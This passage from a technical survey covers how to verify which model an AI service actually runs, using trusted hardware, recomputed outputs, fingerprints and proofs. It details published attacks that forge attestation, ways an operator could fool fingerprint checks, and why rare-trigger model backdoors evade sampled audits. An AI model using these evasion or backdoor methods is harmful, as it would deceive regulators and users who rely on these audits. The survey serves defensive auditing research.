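These figures come from single runs, which can be off by about two percentage points. When Asad and Grunseid repeated the longest test five times in each of two sessions, the median losses were 3.6 and 2.8 percent, so 1.1 percent is probably too low.

Longer prompts reduce the overhead in some setups and increase it in others. With 256-token answers, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 9.0 percent of its speed on 4,000-token prompts and 14.5 percent on 32,000-token ones. The server had split each of its attention layers between two GPUs, so longer prompts meant more encrypted traffic. Qwen3.5-397B ran without that split, and its loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent over the same range. Teams can reduce the overhead by splitting a model no further than necessary. On four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7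 ran at 94 percent of its eight-GPU speed, with about half the percentage loss.

Loading the weights is also slower with protection, but it happens only at start-up. Asad and Grunseid measured CPU-to-GPU transfer speeds of 51.6 GB per second without protection and 3.5 to about 10 GB per second with it, depending on the test. At those speeds, copying 140 GB of weights to one B200 would take 2.7 seconds without protection and 14 to 40 seconds with it. They did not measure how long the protected virtual machine takes to boot or how long attestation takes.

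Protection also interferes with compilation. The hardware restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. A compiler that chooses kernels by timing them may then get meaningless measurements, including negative times. Asad and Grunseid changed the compiler's tuner to use another clock. Alternatively, a team could tune the model on an unprotected machine of the same type and load the saved kernel choices into the TEE. The verifier would then also have a fixed digest to expect.

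### Earlier hardware and the claim that TEEs are impractical

The H100 was NVIDIA's first generation of GPU with a protected mode, and published results for it vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested one H100 with Mistral-7B at ten requests per second and Qwen3-30B-A3B at five. In this mode, time to first token rose by 21.8 percent for Mistral and 27.8 percent for Qwen. Total throughput fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for Mistral and from 994 to 820 for Qwen.

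Wang and colleagues describe these as drops of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but they divided the losses by the protected speed. As shares of the unprotected speed, the losses are 15 and 17 percent. The larger model also stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests under protection, compared with 40 without it. An operator who measured only a lightly loaded server would therefore buy too few machines. The larger model had the higher overhead here, so increasing model size does not by itself reduce overhead.

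*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent on H100s, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the later H200, where transfers between CPU and GPU again caused the overhead.

*Confidential LLM Inference* also ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters entirely on protected Intel CPUs. Protection reduced throughput by less than 10 percent and increased latency by less than 20 percent. These figures are relative to unprotected CPUs, which are themselves slow at running language models. In the tests by Schnabl and colleagues, an unprotected GPU was about 110 times as fast as their CPU-only enclave. They expected a production version on protected GPUs to have an overhead "as small as 5×", an estimate that now looks pessimistic.

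In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call running whole fine-tuning or inference pipelines inside TEEs "impractical for large models due to memory constraints and performance overhead". They use the claim to motivate AFTUNE, a system that recomputes only samples of the work inside a TEE. The claim is reasonable for the common TEEs they list, such as Intel's SGX and ARM's TrustZone, which protect CPUs.

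It no longer holds for inference on the newest GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, ten times the size of the 70-billion-parameter example. Asad and Grunseid served a 397-billion-parameter model on them under protection.

The evidence on training is less settled. On eight B200 GPUs, protected mode made training steps for models of 41 and 43 billion parameters 11 to 13 percent longer, or 24 percent longer with one-byte arithmetic. Larger training runs need many machines, and protected mode blocks the direct network path between GPUs in different machines. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of that restriction. Jin and colleagues note that many other accelerators lack consistent TEE support, so a provider that uses them may need a different method.

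### Devices inserted between the memory and the processor

Server TEEs encrypt their memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Someone watching the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them, and can sometimes work out a secret key from the pattern. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of two 2025 attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot.

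WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also uses an interposer. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the device cost less than $1,000 in second-hand electronics and let the team extract the key that signs a server's SGX reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that the attack took under 45 minutes. The team used a forged report to join the Secret Network blockchain's test network, which then sent them the secret seed it was meant to share only with genuine TEEs.

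Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham built Battering RAM, a device that costs less than €50. Its interposer redirects protected memory addresses, so an attacker can read encrypted data, corrupt it or replay old data. KU Leuven says that the attack leaves no trace and needs only limited physical access, for example through a data centre's maintenance staff. It works on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and *A $50 'Battering RAM' Can Bust Confidential Computing* reports that it also breaks AMD's attestation.

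Both attacks targeted servers with DDR4 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended WireTap to DDR5, again for under $1,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully trusted and up to date. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on a computer with no TEE protection. The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, but a server's operator already has that. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted a signing key from an application inside a protected virtual machine, but this does not let an attacker forge AMD's own reports.

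Chuang and colleagues could also pass NVIDIA's attestation while running a language-model application with no protection. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own, and the forged CPU report made the combination look valid, so they did not need to break the GPU. SecurityWeek quotes them as explaining that NVIDIA's system relies on the protected virtual machine as its trust anchor.

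For a model server, a forged CPU report could contain the digest of the official weights while the machine ran something else. It could also contain a public key for which the operator held the private key. The user's software would accept the report and encrypt its requests with that public key, and the operator could read them.

The processor makers do not plan to fix the weakness. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for offering no mitigation. AMD gave a similar reply to Battering RAM. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change how current processors encrypt memory. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write but protected only 512 MB of memory,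 compared with up to 1 TB on servers. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes "is not realistic as of 2026".

Another physical attack lets an attacker run code on the security processor inside AMD's server chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) places the attack outside the threat model but makes an exception by recommending firmware updates for the EPYC 7003 to 9005 series.

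### Attacks that need only software

Vendors do promise protection against malicious software on the host, so attacks through software contradict their claims more directly. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that a malicious host can change how an AMD processor routes memory traffic while it boots, which causes the security processor to set up the protection incorrectly. The host can then read and write the protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time. An attacker with write access could also change the weights after the machine had measured them, without forging a report. *BREAKFAST* (2026) describes another attack through the same part of the chip and calls the problem systemic.

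A firmware update normally restores trust after such a discovery, because verifiers can reject reports from older versions. On AMD processors, the signing key depends on the firmware version. Each chip holds a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly. For one layer of firmware, the rule is roughly:

seed for version v = root seed hashed 255 − v times

Firmware version 20 uses 235 rounds of hashing to produce its seed, and version 21 uses 234. Someone who breaks version 20 and steals its seed can hash it again to get the seed for version 19. They cannot reverse the hash to get the seed for version 21, so the old firmware can't sign a report as the new one.

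Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) defeated this scheme on AMD's EPYC Milan processors by extracting the root seed that determines every firmware version's seed. Their attack, BadFuse, requires full control of the host and its firmware storage but no device inside the machine. An attacker can then forge a valid report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released. The version number in a Milan chip's report may therefore be false, which undermines Hugenroth and colleagues' defence of attestable builds. A cautious verifier would have to reject the whole processor generation unless it trusted the operator.

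AMD told Shen and Qin that BadFuse needed no action because it depends on an earlier attack that exploits an already disclosed vulnerability. BadFuse does depend on that attack, but the flaw is in permanent code on the chip and a malicious host can reload the old firmware, so the earlier disclosure does not protect the verifier.

Other attacks work without breaking attestation. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lets a malicious host corrupt a program inside SEV-SNP if each processor core runs two threads at once. AMD announced a fix in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*.

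In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts from language-model servers protected by Intel's TDX. The tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a table on the CPU, and the host can observe which parts of the table it touches. A protected GPU does not prevent the leak, which occurs before the GPU receives anything. A server could therefore prove correctly which model it had loaded and still expose every prompt. All three generations of Xeon processors that the team tested were affected. The team also wrote a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 whose memory accesses look the same for any text, with an acceptable slowdown.

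| Attack | Processors | What the attacker needs | Forged reports | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX servers with DDR4 | Physical access and under $1,000 | Yes | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP servers with DDR4 | Brief physical access and under €50 | Attestation broken on AMD | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| TEE.fail | Intel Xeon (4th and 5th generation, Xeon 6) and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 | Physical access, control of the kernel and under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
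| Fabricked | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Yes | Firmware updates, according to Shen and Qin |
| BadFuse | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the host's software and firmware | Yes, for any firmware version | No action |
| StackWarp | AMD SEV-SNP with two threads per core | Control of the host's software | Not shown | Fix released |
| TDXRay | Three generations of Intel Xeon with TDX | Control of the host's software | No | Intel's threat model excludes such leaks |

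### When the operator guards the machines, and when the operator is the suspect

For a bank that runs a model in its own locked data centre, attestation is still good evidence of whether an intruder has replaced the model. An intruder on the network can't insert a device into a memory slot, and the bank can restrict and record who services the machines. The greater worry is an intruder who gains control of the host's software, so the bank should install firmware updates promptly, run one thread per core if it hasn't applied the StackWarp fix, and avoid Milan processors for this purpose. A bribed technician remains a risk. The experiments show that such a person could succeed, but they don't measure how often anyone tries, because the researchers attacked machines they controlled.

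A regulator may suspect that an AI company passed an audit with one model and serves another. The company owns the servers, controls their kernels and can open them whenever it likes. It can easily afford an interposer, and it could use a key extracted from one Intel processor to sign false reports for any number of other computers. If the company also supplies the only evidence about where its machines are, the regulator should give a valid report little more weight than the company's own signed statement.

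The main remedy so far is to have someone else vouch for where the hardware is. The WireTap team advises networks not to let arbitrary operators join as trusted nodes. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. Flashbots, which runs services in TEEs, has designed a protocol that combines evidence from the chip maker and the data centre's operator. Intel has announced a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement.

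These measures would help if the AI company rented its servers from a cloud provider that the regulator trusted and that refused to tamper with them. If the company owned the data centre, it would be vouching for its own servers. The regulator would then need its own inspectors at the site, or a way to check the model's answers without relying on the company's hardware.

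## Experiments that check a server's outputs by recomputing them

A verifier, such as a regulator, that can't rely on a company's hardware can check the server's outputs instead. The server logs each request with the answer it gave. The verifier picks some of these records, reruns the requests on a separate machine using the model the company claims to use, and compares the results. The verifier needs the model's weights, so the method suits anyone checking an open model, developers checking the cloud companies that serve their models, and regulators with access to the weights.

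The verifier already has the full answer, so it can run the request and answer through the model together and get the scores for every position at once, instead of generating the answer again one token at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often gives three to five times the throughput. It also keeps later positions comparable, because one early disagreement can't make the two texts diverge.

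### Why an honest server changes its answer

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so the server always picked the highest-scoring token. The test still produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

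When a language model answers a request, it almost never uses GPU operations that add numbers in whatever order parallel threads finish, though many engineers blame these operations for differences between outputs. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical bits every time. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers.

A server's output can vary with the number of other requests in the batch. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Users can't control how many other people are using the service, so the answers seem to them to vary at random.

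### Kernels that ignore the batch size

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for each request in the same order however many requests arrive. Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three operations in the model that contain sums:

1. Normalization rescales a list of numbers by their typical size. One core always sums the whole list, even if other cores are idle.
2. Matrix multiplication uses one kernel configuration for every batch size. This costs about 20 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's own library.
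3. Attention sums over all the earlier text. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 on a quiet server and use a different number of parts on a busy one. The new kernel fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The price is speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version, also from September 2025. Both teams measured a model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU:

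| Serving software and attention kernel | Workload | Ordinary time | Batch-invariant time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, first version | 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens | 26 s | 55 s | 112% |
| vLLM, improved attention | The same | 26 s | 42 s | 62% |
| SGLang, FlashInfer | 256 requests, 1,024 tokens in and out | 30.9 s | 44.0 s | 43% |
| SGLang, FlashInfer | 256 requests, 8,192 tokens in and out | 1,624 s | 2,020 s | 24% |
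| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | 256 requests, 1,024 tokens in and out | 34.7 s | 44.1 s | 27% |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 requests, 1,024 tokens in and out | 36.9 s | 57.3 s | 55% |

LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for the first two SGLang kernels and aims to bring it below 20 percent. It recommends the mode mainly for debugging.

vLLM has since added a batch-invariant mode of its own, still in beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists models on which its developers have tested the mode, among them DeepSeek-V3 and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. It warns that the mode may be slower but gives no figure. For some models on recent NVIDIA processors, the mode also runs without torch.compile. A team that had compared the graphs of its compiled model would then be serving a different program from the one it checked.

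The guarantee has not always held. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025), a short student project, reports that none of the small models tested were batch-invariant under vLLM's first implementation, although the students did not test the model its developers had used. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a developer's blog post, traces an intermittent failure on NVIDIA's L4 processors, where checking four tokens at a time sometimes gave a different answer from producing them one at a time.

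When the mode works, a verifier with the same GPU type and software can require identical results. This is the strictest possible comparison because it leaves no margin of error for an attacker to exploit. But a different GPU or library version can still change the numbers, and many operators won't accept a one-third loss of speed, so other methods allow for some numerical noise.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

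In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), the server saves a small fingerprint of its internal values along with the answer. After every 32 tokens, it takes the output of the model's last hidden layer (4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B) and keeps the 128 largest values. Rounding disturbs large values less than small ones, so an honest verifier that recomputes these values should find nearly the same 128.

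TOPLOC treats each position and its value as a point, finds a polynomial that passes through all the points, and saves only the coefficients. Each coefficient takes two bytes, while saving a value with its position would take six. For example, if position 1 holds the value 5 and position 2 holds 7, both points lie on the line 2x + 3, so the server saves 2 and 3. A verifier whose own largest values are at positions 1 and 2 evaluates the line there and gets 5 and 7. A verifier running a different model would probably look at other positions, where the line gives numbers unrelated to that model's values. TOPLOC does the same with 128 points and whole-number arithmetic.

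The main test compares the exponents of 128 numbers, which give their rough size, and rejects the answer if more than 38 differ. Honest runs never exceeded 28 mismatches across several GPU types and attention kernels. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using another model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the thresholds after examining results from some of the same tests, so error rates could be higher on new models and hardware.

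They also acknowledge that TOPLOC has difficulty with one-byte arithmetic and slight fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues go further, writing that its single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization, the storage of numbers in fewer bits. The fingerprint itself seems adequate, because when they trained a separate classifier for each model on TOPLOC's fingerprints, it detected four-bit weights from a few tokens.

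The paper's own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, is simpler. The server and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same projection, which compresses thousands of internal values into a few numbers. They then measure the distance between their results. In the hardest comparison, with the server on A100 processors and the verifier on H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32.

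An operator can get around both kinds of fingerprint by generating an answer with a small model, running the finished text once through the large one, and saving the genuine fingerprint this produces. The check shows that the large model could have processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

### Checking the choice of words

Token-DiFR, the other method in the same paper, examines the choice itself. Servers such as vLLM pick a token at random by adding noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can generate the same noise. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the verifier calculates these totals:

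| Candidate | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 5.10 | 0.40 | 5.50 |
| New | 4.60 | 0.88 | 5.48 |
| Boston | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The verifier would have chosen "Queens". If the server chose "New", the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If it chose "Boston", the gap is 4.30, which rounding almost certainly couldn't explain. Token-DiFR caps each gap so that one extreme value doesn't dominate, then averages the gaps over many tokens.

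Honest servers and verifiers picked the same token more than 98 percent of the time. Without the seed, several tokens would be legitimate at each position, and a dishonest operator could exploit that freedom. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated this on a simpler test that measures only how probable the chosen tokens were. By adjusting the temperature of a compressed model, they made that test little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

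Token-DiFR would also suit detecting the hidden brand preferences that Camargo describes. TOPLOC's fingerprint would still match, because a rule that adjusts word probabilities acts after the last hidden layer. A verifier using the sampling seed would see that the server chose the favoured brand when its recomputed score was too low to win. The mismatch would not identify the cause, since a changed prompt or a sampling bug could also produce one.

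The method performed worst on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. When the verifier had to accept results from both A100 and H200 processors, the standard score failed to detect a server using a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare large gaps restored good detection. Karvonen and colleagues also left one honest implementation out of the main comparison because its results differed from vLLM's about as much as those of a server that compressed its cache, so someone has to decide how much variation counts as honest.

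### A check that doesn't run the large model

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks outputs without recomputing them. In its setting, a platform connects users with small computing companies, any of which might secretly run a cheaper model than the one agreed. The platform trains a small network on the internal values that the agreed model produces for many prompts. The company runs this network on the internal values from its own model and returns about 4 KB of output. The user's software uses that output to predict a label, which it can also calculate directly from the prompt and a secret number. The prediction should be accurate only if the agreed model processed the prompt.

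If the check doesn't use the secret, an attacker can calculate a passing response without running any language model, and this attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. Even with the secret, an attacker who collects several hundred responses under one secret can learn to imitate them, so the platform has to keep changing it.

SVIP examines only the prompt, so a company could process the prompt with the large model and generate the answer with a small one. Sun and colleagues tested substitutes with at most 7 billion parameters against models with 13 to 70 billion. Telling these apart is easier than recognising a compressed copy of the same model.

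| Method | What the server reveals | What the method detected | Honest results flagged | Verifier's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Every substituted model and altered prompt tested | None in the tests | One pass through the model, 81 ms in one test |
| Activation-DiFR | From under 1 to about 7 bytes per token in most tests | Four-bit weights within about 2 to 4 tokens | Limit set at 1% | One pass through the model |
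| Token-DiFR | The answer and the random seed | Four-bit weights within 300 tokens; a compressed cache within 1,000 to 5,000 | Limit set at 1% | One pass through the model |
| SVIP | About 4 KB per request | At least 97.5% of responses from smaller models | 3.0% to 4.4% | Under 0.01 s, without the large model |

In the SVIP error rates given here, a false positive is an honest company that fails the check, as in most security work. Sun and colleagues call this a "false negative".

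### Records that a client can audit later

A company that keeps its weights secret can't hand them to an outside verifier. AFTUNE, the system by Jin and colleagues, lets a client check such a model in pieces:

1. The company publishes digests of the weights in advance.
2. As the server answers a request, it saves the values that pass between blocks of layers and sends the client their digests.
3. The client later chooses a block, which the company could not have predicted.
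4. A TEE at the company loads the block's weights and saved input, checks their digests, recomputes the block and compares the result with the saved output.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so an operator who tampers with the computation leaves at least one block whose output doesn't follow from its input. If Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers are split into eight blocks and only one has a wrong output, checking one random block has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. If the operator replaced the whole model, almost any block would fail the check.

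Recording added 4 to 14 percent to the response time of Llama-3.1-8B and 7 to 15 percent to that of Qwen3-14B. It used 0.8 to 3.8 MB of storage per request, and verification took 6 to 27 seconds. The TEE had 16 GB of memory, which was enough because it never had to hold the whole model.

AFTUNE can also audit fine-tuning. Recording the process increased training time for the two models by 11 to 36 percent. Checking 5 percent of the blocks would catch a company that skipped a quarter of the training steps 87 percent of the time. Small, concentrated changes are much harder to find. With larger blocks, a client who checked half of them would have only a 50 percent chance of catching a change to 10 percent of the parameters.

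The comparison has to tolerate rounding errors, and Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker's changes could be small enough to pass as rounding. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, the smallest changes that altered a model's prediction were often no larger than ordinary rounding errors. They therefore call for numbers of at least four bytes, which reduce those errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But bfloat16 was their default setting, and the overheads they report don't appear to account for switching to four-byte numbers. For the 70-billion-parameter example, four-byte weights would take 280 GB instead of 140 GB.

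AFTUNE also has the problem that led the regulator to use recomputation. Its TEE uses Intel's SGX or TDX, and a company with an extracted signing key could forge the TEE's reports. Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the TEE from their scope.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs, which Ron and Monperrus applied to compilation, can also show that an answer came from a particular model, without trusted hardware and without revealing the weights. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, and each answer comes with a proof that those weights produced it. Checking the proof involves no tolerance that an attacker could exploit, but generating it is extremely slow.

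Karvonen and colleagues cite two systems, zkTorch and zkLLM. The first takes about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove a single token from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the largest model in these comparisons, zkLLM takes 986 seconds to make the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof, but Sun and colleagues report 3.95 seconds for that step, so checking is probably quick.

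Ong and colleagues estimate that, for a 2,000-token answer, zkLLM would take 23 days to commit to the model's weights and 18 days for the second step. The first figure may be far too high, because a company should need to commit to fixed weights only once. Even so, Jin and colleagues (2026) put the overhead of leading systems at thousands of times ordinary execution.

Most of these systems also require the developer to rewrite the model as a circuit of additions and multiplications. This restricts which operations the model can use and rules out fast serving software such as vLLM. The proof would cover the rewritten model instead of the compiled program that a server normally runs.

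### How many requests to check

Suppose an operator alters 1 percent of its answers and a verifier checks 500 requests, chosen at random, with a test that never makes a mistake. The chance of catching at least one altered answer is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

Recomputing 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost a dollar or two, based on Karvonen and colleagues' estimate that running a model costs a few dollars per million tokens.

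The verifier must select outputs at random, and the server must not be able to predict which ones will be checked. Anyone can check an open model today by requesting answers at temperature 0, which needs no seed, but an operator could recognise such requests and cheat only on the others. The server should have to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will examine.

Real tests also make mistakes. If a test wrongly flags 3 percent of honest answers, as SVIP does for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, 500 honest answers will produce about 15 false alarms. A server that altered 1 percent of its answers would produce about 20 alarms. Because chance alone typically shifts the count by about four in either direction, 20 alarms would be weak evidence of tampering. Token-DiFR has a similar difficulty with subtle changes. It needs thousands of tokens to detect them and judges those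 tokens as a group, so averaging could hide a few altered answers.

A backdoor with a rare trigger defeats the estimate completely. Suppose a service answers 10 million requests and 20 of them contain the trigger. The share of altered answers is then 0.0002 percent instead of 1 percent, and 500 perfect checks have this chance of including one:

1 − (1 − 0.000002)^500 ≈ 0.1%

The verifier would need about 1.5 million checks for a 95 percent chance of detection. An attacker who controls the trigger can also send it only once, when it matters.

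Requests without the trigger may not reveal a backdoor. If the backdoor is a branch added to the graph, every fingerprint will typically match until the trigger appears. A backdoor trained into the server's copy of the weights would slightly shift the internal values even on ordinary requests, but Ong and colleagues expect such small changes to be hard to detect.

Even recomputing a triggered request reveals a backdoor only if the verifier's copy lacks it. As with rebuilding, the check would pass if both sides had used *ImpNet*'s corrupt compiler. A verifier who ran the uncompiled model or used an unrelated compiler could see the difference, but every other comparison would contain more harmless noise. If the backdoor was already in the official graph or weights, every faithful copy would reproduce it.

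## Observations of public repositories and deployed services

The attack experiments show what an altered model can do, but not how many altered models people download. The best evidence on this comes from two scans of public repositories, neither of which has found a backdoor that anyone has shown to work. The evidence about defences is firmer, because publishers announce when they sign models and companies describe the attested services they run.

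### Scanner flags on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the only major model hub with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). One of them is Guardian, from the security company Protect AI, which began working with the hub in October 2024. By 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, according to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*. That is nearly seven issues per flagged model. If each model has its own repository, Guardian flagged about 3.7 percent of the repositories.

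The total includes several kinds of problem. Guardian scans for files that can run code when loaded, archives that can write to the file system when unpacked, and graphs that resemble backdoors. Protect AI gives no separate count for the suspicious graphs. Guardian flags any ability to run code "regardless of intent", so many of the flagged files may be harmless.

Childress and colleagues describe these findings inconsistently. In their introduction, they present them as "real-world evidence" and attribute all 352,000 issues to graphs that resemble backdoors, which goes well beyond what Protect AI reported. Their wording later in the survey fits the evidence, since they call the findings suspicious and write that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the branches. Their list of real-world incidents also includes the structural backdoors in TrojAI, but these are test material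 because TrojAI is a US government benchmark.

The scanner's documentation has a similar inconsistency. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-ONNX-200*, which explains the flag for ONNX graphs, says that a flagged model contains a backdoor, but individual scan results are labeled only "Suspicious". The documentation describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output, but parallel paths are also common in networks without backdoors. A skip connection, for example, adds a layer's input to its output, so the result is f(x) + x instead of f(x). Demonstrating that a flagged model has a backdoor would require finding an input that activates the path and showing that the output then changes in a way the model's design doesn't explain.

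Childress and colleagues name only one example, SoccerTwos.onnx, a small network that plays a simulated football game. Many people have uploaded such files because training one is an exercise in a Hugging Face course, as dawnandscience's *ML-Agents SoccerTwos Model for Deep RL Course Unit 7* shows. Hugging Face marks the file as suspicious in Tseaver's *poca-SoccerTwos-fixed*. It marks 20 files in daniilxcode's *poca-SoccerTwos*, so a single learner can add 20 findings to the total. Those 20 files may well be copies saved at different stages of one training run.

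Students on the same course are unlikely to have each planted a backdoor. The course's software probably exports every network with some ordinary feature that matches the scanner's rule. The same flag appears on another small game-playing model in Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* (2024), and on a model in NVIDIA's own repository in Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* (2026), scanned on 27 July 2026. However, a compromised exporter would also put the same branch in everyone's file, as *ImpNet*'s compiler did. Comparing a flagged graph with the network's original design would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

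### False alarms, missed threats and real malware

There is better evidence about the accuracy of flags on pickle files, a Python format that can run code as it loads. JFrog (2025) examined every Hugging Face model that a pickle scan had labeled "unsafe" and judged more than 96 percent of the labels to be false alarms. Many came from a rule that flagged `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of a program by name and is used in many harmless models. JFrog sells a competing scanner, and its figure covers only pickle files, so it can't be used to estimate how many of Protect AI's 352,000 issues are real.

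JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. The company worries that users will learn to ignore the label. A release gate that relied on such flags would have the same problem.

Scanners also miss threats. JFrog found a model that Hugging Face had marked as safe although it fetched and loaded a second, malicious model from another repository. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's scans at the time had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. ReversingLabs reported two models that contained actual malicious code and had also not been labeled "unsafe".

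Those two models are confirmed cases of harmful uploads, but the attackers hid ordinary malware in pickle files and did not change the networks' graphs. A file format that can't hold code is a more obvious defence than any of the three checks, and it removes the danger with less effort.

### What the scan of ONNX graphs measured

The scan by Küchler and colleagues provides stronger evidence about a narrower problem, because each of its 269 findings is a file in which one user's input can affect another user's result. All of these leaks came from an ordinary rounding operation, so the scan found no sign of the within-batch attack that the researchers had designed.

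The 269 files are 16 percent of the 1,680 in the scan and 43 percent of the 630 for which the checker reached a result. Neither figure estimates how common such leaks are on Hugging Face as a whole. All 1,680 files came from 519 repositories belonging to one group, the ONNX Community, and many were versions of the same model. The researchers also chose to scan the one-byte and two-byte versions. A common method for producing one-byte models uses the leaking operation, so a sample with fewer one-byte models would have contained fewer leaks.

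### Who signs models and who checks the signatures

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using the OMS format. It describes NGC as the first major hub to offer signed models. The website shows a "Signed" badge, and NVIDIA's command-line program lists which versions have signatures.

Under NVIDIA's instructions for verifying a model, users download the model, its signature and the certificate from NGC. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three, and the check would pass. A user who had saved the genuine certificate earlier would notice the change.

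Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, had made less progress by mid-2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) states that the project "integrated" OMS into Kaggle, but then describes the work as an experiment and its features as a prototype. In this design, an author uploads a model as usual, and the hub automatically signs it with the author's account identity, verifies the signature and displays the result. Users have to do almost nothing, but anyone who looks only at the displayed result is trusting the hub, which a signature should make unnecessary. Users could also download the signature and check it themselves.

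Hugging Face displays scan results beside each file but does not appear to sign uploads automatically. A publisher can still add an OMS signature to a repository.

Nobody seems to have published a count of users who verify model signatures. NVIDIA and OpenSSF give none, and download figures would not help, because users can download a signature without checking it. For comparison with ordinary software, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes an older signing scheme for Ruby packages. The installer checks those signatures if the user specifies a trust policy, and the official guide calls the scheme rarely used.

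Newer systems create the evidence automatically. npm, the main JavaScript package registry, introduced provenance statements as an option in April 2023. Since July 2025 it has generated them by default for projects that publish through its short-lived credentials. PyPI, the Python registry, has supported similar statements since November 2024. Nesbitt also cites an analysis of 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, which found that the main obstacles to adoption were complex implementation and unclear communication.

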